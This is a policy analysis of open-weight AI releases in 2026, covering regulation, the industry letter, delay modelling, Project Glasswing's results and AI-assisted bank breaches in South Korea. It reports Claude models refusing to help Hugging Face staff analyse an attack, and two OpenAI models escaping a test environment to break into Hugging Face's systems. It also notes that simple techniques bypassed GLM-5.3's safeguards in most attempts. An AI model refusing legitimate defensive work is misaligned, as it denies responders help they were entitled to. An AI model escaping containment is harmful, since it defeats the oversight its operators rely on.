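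China's government has more power over the developers likely to publish first. The most capable open-weight models of 2026 came from the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. China's rules on generative AI have mostly concerned the content of services offered to the public, and a national standards committee has advised open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses. According to press reports, the government has also considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models.

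| Rule or proposal | Effect on open weights | Power over the leading Chinese publishers |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Framework (withdrawn) | Exempted them | None |
| EU AI Act | Requires testing and incident reports for models with systemic risk | Can fine them and close the European market, but can't stop release elsewhere |
| California's SB 53 | Requires safety information and incident reports | Little, since their models probably fall below the threshold |
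| House chairmen's proposals | Would keep Chinese models out of some American systems | Reduces their sales but not their releases |
| Chinese limits on foreign access (reportedly considered) | Might keep the best weights in China | Could bind them all at once |

Persuading one of several suppliers to hold back usually delays the first release by only weeks. A Chinese rule could restrain several of the fastest suppliers at once, but it would work only if developers stopped publishing their best weights altogether, because a file that thousands of Chinese companies could download would soon leak abroad. Beijing might adopt such a rule to protect China's technological position, with little concern about foreign criminals, but would give up some of the influence that Chinese companies gain from the worldwide use of their models.

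### The dispute over open release

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 turned open weights into a political dispute in Washington. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* cites reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), dated 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It had 77 signatories at first, and the version Microsoft posted in August lists more than 200.

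The signatories admit that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions. Their main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI whatever the law says, so defenders need comparably strong models they can adapt. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

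Most of the signatories would profit from open weights. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the effort, sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. Many of the smaller companies build products on models that others paid to train. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they mainly sell closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that refused to sign.

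The best evidence for the defenders' argument comes from an incident that July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first asked Claude models to help analyse the attack. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between studying an exploit and using one. The staff then made progress with a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Brookings sells no models, though it has accepted donations from technology companies. The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but a closed developer could solve that problem by giving a less restricted model only to verified defenders.

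Brookings also opposes a ban on Chinese models. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese makers won markets elsewhere. The comparison is about competition and has little bearing on misuse. But a ban on use by American companies would do little to keep the models from small actors, so supporters of openness and people worried about misuse could both reasonably oppose it.

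OpenAI's position is less clear. On 17 August, only weeks after the company signed the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with strong cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company can oppose a broad ban and still worry about one model, but a warning about a competitor's cheaper product also serves OpenAI's business.

Anthropic faces the same suspicion more sharply. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports accusations that it wants to shield its closed models from competition. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban. In Anthropic's statement, he instead called for controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic would clearly benefit from the first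 two, which would slow its Chinese rivals, but that doesn't make its reasons wrong.

Amodei's main reason concerns biology. The industry letter assumes that defenders gain at least as much as attackers from a widely available model. That may be true of software, where the same model can find a flaw and help repair it. But Amodei worries that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He wants testing to determine the size of this danger. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no clear effect on finished work, but it used older models.

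Several groups have proposed making openness depend on such tests. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want a model's release conditions to tighten as its tested risk rises. In Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users. Tse and colleagues divide models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which release stops. They also recommend a lower danger threshold for an open-weight model than for an equally capable closed one, because the developer can't fall back on monitoring or account bans if the open model's safeguards fail.

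Thinking Machines favours expanding access in steps, from a monitored service for a few users to general access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. One intermediate step is hosted fine-tuning, the service Thinking Machines itself sells, in which users adapt a model without receiving its weights and the host can still cut them off. This keeps many of the benefits of openness.

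These proposals depend on tests that can justify a release as well as stop one. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Thinking Machines itself says it has not settled what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next. A developer that waits for better evidence loses customers to one that doesn't. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Z.ai's framework leaves the final decision with the developer. Anthropic's call for mandatory testing would change that only if governments could refuse a release, and China's government would be the one making that decision for the models most likely to come out first.

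## What a delay is worth, and to whom

GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A delay that long can be valuable or nearly worthless, depending on who has to wait and what defenders get done in that time.

### Different waits for different groups

Commey built a mathematical model of what happens when a developer withholds a dangerous AI system from the public. Other people look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, an account bought through an intermediary or a foreign competitor's release. Each person finds one at a random time, at a constant rate that depends on their group. If a group's rate is λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the share of the group that has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

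In the baseline case, skilled attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders who are shut out of the restricted model have a rate of 0.70. After six months, 1 − e^(−0.475), or 38%, of the attackers have a substitute, compared with 1 − e^(−0.35), or 30%, of the defenders. Opportunists, who misuse a model only if it is easy to get, have a rate near zero. A public release would supply everyone who is still waiting:

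| Group | Average wait | Have a substitute after six months | Would gain access from a public release then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 13 months | 38% | 62% |
| Shut-out defenders | 17 months | 30% | 70% |
| Opportunists | Very long | Almost none | Almost all |

A restriction therefore favours skilled attackers over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster. That does not make release the better choice, because the table shows that opportunists gain the most from it. Access may also be worth more to one group than to another. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. Releasing the model after a year then still adds slightly more to attackers' capabilities than to defenders'.

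Nobody has measured these rates. Commey chose illustrative values for them and compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of the combinations. Giving defenders the model first and publishing it later came out best in 31%, keeping it permanently restricted in 18%, and publishing it with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, the share for permanent restriction rose to 32%.

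### One release for everyone

The model assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. Commey acknowledges that this rules out common shocks, which affect all groups at once. An open release is such a shock, as when the same GLM-5.3 file became available to skilled attackers, shut-out defenders and opportunists on the same day.

At the baseline rates, skilled attackers find a substitute four and a half months sooner than defenders on average. That gap shrinks to six days if everyone still waiting after 143 days, the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3's weights, gets a substitute on that day. The average wait is then (1 − e^(−λT))/λ, where T is 143 days in years. It comes to 119 days for attackers and 125 for defenders. The gap is small because most attackers and most defenders are still waiting when the weights come out.

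If an open-weight equivalent follows within months, a restriction gives skilled attackers little advantage over defenders, but it also stops protecting against opportunists once that equivalent is released. Safeguards in the open model could preserve some of that protection. Commey assumes as a baseline that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. That looks too high for GLM-5.3, because Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

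Having a model's weights also doesn't mean being able to use them. A rural hospital can download GLM-5.3 but may have nobody who can run it and check its findings. Commey tested what happens when attackers and defenders get the weights on the same day but need different amounts of time to put them to use. Immediate release was better than first giving defenders exclusive access only if defenders learned to use the model sooner than skilled attackers did.

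### The condition for a useful head start

A defenders-only period is useful if the defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the period lasts τ years, Commey's formula for the probability of success is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

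With the attackers' rate at 0.95, it gives these results:

| Length of the defenders-only period | Defenders need 5 months on average | Defenders need 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 143 days | 54% | 15% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |
| No public release | 72% | 34% |

Speeding up defenders helps more than lengthening the delay. Defenders who need five months do better with a 143-day delay than defenders who need two years would do with permanent secrecy. The two-week row matches how long Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights.

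### What Project Glasswing fixed

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders such a head start. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its progress report from 22 May, shows that some partners used the time well. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These companies can repair their own code and send out an update. Together, the partners found 10,000 serious flaws, but the report doesn't give the total number they had fixed.

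Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and companies everywhere build into their products. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By 22 May it had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 of them, or 14%. A patch took two weeks on average, though this early average probably leaves out the slowest repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

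The head start had largely run out before these repairs were done. Reviewers had confirmed 4,576 flaws by 26 August, around when GLM-5.3's weights came out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in early September Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repairs, while its detailed ledger listed 202. Maintainers had therefore fixed between 4% and 9% of the confirmed flaws.

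The two counts still disagreed in November. The ledger listed 217 repairs on 2 November, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) put the number at 629 by the end of the month. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the lower figure to call the project a "staggering failure". But VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, so the ledger probably misses many repairs. Even 629 is about a tenth of the 6,009 flaws that reviewers had confirmed by 2 November.

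The number of flaws found also overstates the danger removed. Outside reviewers confirmed that 94% of the candidates they checked were real flaws. But among the flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six others as low severity. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had not released enough detail for others to check its claims. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. That could mean most were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time.

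Reviewing software flaws had become slower than finding them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. The service sends findings straight to projects that sign up, which saves Anthropic's reviewers time but leaves more of the checking to maintainers. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and passes them to the people who can fix them. The announcement did not report how quickly anyone had repaired the flaws.

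Waiting also became riskier as more models became able to find the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600, although irregular updates make the exact timing uncertain. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives this rediscovery as a reason for allowing maintainers less time before the company publishes a flaw. From January 2027 they will have 30 days instead of 90 for serious flaws and 45 days for others. The policy allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as that used in critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers to act, but publishing an unfixed flaw also helps attackers.

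### Defenders outside the programme

Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, most of them organisations whose software many others rely on. An Anthropic post, summarised in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, described adding roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic widened access again in October by merging Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and creating three access levels. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3.

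Organisations outside the programme still benefit when a partner repairs software they use, provided they install the update. A clinic whose staff use Firefox, for example, benefits from Mozilla's repairs without having access to Mythos Preview. But nobody in the programme was checking the clinic's own booking system or network settings. Publicly available models helped some of these organisations. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for scanning a company's own code, customers used one such model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

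In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers who use a closed model risk exposure because the provider records what they ask. GLM-5.2 let them work in private just as the United States was denying defenders its best model. Saxe wants the strongest models to reach security teams and the companies that build their tools, even if attackers sometimes get access too.

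That criticism is partly fair, since Glasswing admitted only a small fraction of the organisations that need defending. Saxe also claims that defenders had no access to Mythos, but Glasswing's partners did.

In the best documented case of harm to a defender, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack on its systems in July. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work through. Commey suggests that providers offer identified responders an emergency mode, with a separate workspace and a log that nobody can alter, or that important organisations keep a vetted model on their own computers. Neither option requires publishing the weights of the most capable model.

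A developer's own interests are a poor guide to how many defenders should get access. Commey points out that restricting a model protects subscription revenue whether or not it improves security. A company that publishes weights has the opposite incentive, because it gains users while other people suffer most of the harm from misuse.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released, South Korea discovered a series of AI-assisted attacks on its banks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches were discovered on 30 September and by 6 October had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions.

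*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) names five of the lenders. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin 119 and Hana 89. The other two were BNK Busan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank. The three figures add up to much less than 68,000, so either the other institutions lost more data or the totals use different counting methods. The data taken from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

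According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the American security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Anthropic's Claude Code tool, even though Grok 4.6 is a closed model and its provider, xAI, might keep records.

This mix makes it hard to say what GLM-5.3 contributed. The attacks came soon after its release, but it was not the main model, and the attacker might have succeeded without it. According to Donweb's blog, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote one day before CrowdStrike published its findings that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. CrowdStrike's report weakens that argument, but it does not show that the model made the attacks possible.

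The attacker's identity was still unknown in early October. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It based this on the language of the prompts, a Chinese-made security tool and questions about where to sell stolen Korean data. In one session the attacker asked for help with a CV, giving an age of 26 and a university in southern China. But the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make them 19, and the details may be invented. Police did not know whether the attacker was one person or a group, and nobody had confirmed how much data was taken.

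South Korea's president said that people without special skills could now use AI to hack easily. If one person did carry out all the attacks, that would be strong evidence of what a small actor can do with publicly available models. If an experienced group carried them out, AI may mostly have saved the group time.

The chairman of South Korea's financial regulator admitted that its response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". The regulator had been discussing since June whether to relax rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside services, so that banks could use external AI tools to find weaknesses, and was still considering it in October. Domestic regulation, as well as an AI developer's decisions, had limited what these defenders could use.

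### Adaptation, resilience and nonproliferation

If the time before a capability spreads is an adaptation buffer, as Toner calls it, a restriction is valuable mainly for the work people finish while it lasts. Glasswing gives her argument mixed support. Mozilla used the time well, but open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the confirmed flaws when a comparable model's weights were released.

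Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whatever models attackers have. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that good defences often lie outside the AI model. For example, an email provider can block a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. They also think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points of failure and leaves defenders with less experience with the technology. Lawfare similarly argues for spending less effort on guardrails and export bans, and more on improving security in government and business.

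The events of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about nonproliferation more than they support any confidence that defenders will adapt in time. Maintainers could not repair flaws as fast as models found them, and a regulator in a rich country was still debating its rules when the attacks came. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these failures show how much work resilience needs, whatever happens to the models. That is reasonable, but it also means a few extra months can be useful while that work is unfinished.

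The strongest case for nonproliferation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They argue that states should keep AI capable of catastrophic attacks away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards on hosted models. They believe rival states could cooperate on this because none wants terrorists to have such weapons.

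Their argument depends on attackers having a lasting advantage in some fields. A hospital or power company may take months to install an update, and there is no equivalent update to protect people from a new virus. If one successful attack could kill a huge number of people, preparing to recover from it is not enough, and even an imperfect barrier may be worthwhile. But their plan also needs the cooperation of every government whose companies can build such models. China let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3, and chip tracking would not have recalled weights the company had already trained. No group of governments has tried the whole plan, so the events of 2026 show that the existing controls were incomplete, not that full cooperation would fail.

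The two sides disagree partly about which harms to protect against. Fraud and data theft happen constantly, and societies already live with some of both, so improving ordinary defences can do a lot of good. A restriction has to last much longer, or come with much faster defence, to deal with a rare catastrophe.

### Where defence is slow or absent

A simple way to compare software with biology is to count the months when attackers have a capability and the defence against it is not ready. Suppose that people start building the defence when the first frontier model reaches the capability, and that attackers would get an equivalent model at once unless something delays them. A five-month delay then has these effects:

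| Time needed to build the defence | Exposure without a delay | Exposure with a five-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | None |
| 12 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 5 years | 60 months | 55 months |

The five-month delay removes all of the exposure when the defence takes two weeks, but only a twelfth of it when the defence takes five years. It still removes more exposure in the five-year case, five months rather than two weeks, and each of those months could matter much more if the danger is a pandemic. If an attack that could kill millions of people has a 1% chance of happening each year, five fewer months of exposure would lower the chance of such an attack by about 0.4 percentage points. So a short delay can be worth having against a biological threat even though it ends before the defence is finished.

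A delay shortens the period of danger only if a defence eventually arrives. If nobody can build one, five months of restriction postpones the danger without shortening it. People still gain five safer months, and somebody may find a defence later, but any further benefit depends on keeping the restriction in place. For such a threat, nonproliferation makes more sense than a temporary head start.

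Expanding the screening of DNA orders takes much less time than developing a new vaccine, so the useful length of a delay also depends on which defence a government is building.

Shutting out ordinary defenders probably does less harm in biology than in software. Thousands of maintainers know their own code better than any central team, so wide access helps them find and repair flaws. Far fewer people develop vaccines or screen DNA orders, and an AI developer could give verified laboratories access without publishing the weights. Commey's results are consistent with this. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 27% of cases when wide participation added little to defence, and in 60% when it added a lot. Restriction came out best in about 3% of cases when harm from opportunistic misuse was low, and in 38% when it was high.

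An AI model is also a smaller part of a biological attack than of a cyber attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the 2025 trial with novices found no clear effect of AI on how many finished the work. These obstacles may give health authorities more time than the open-closed lag suggests. They would give less time if new models became much better at guiding laboratory work.
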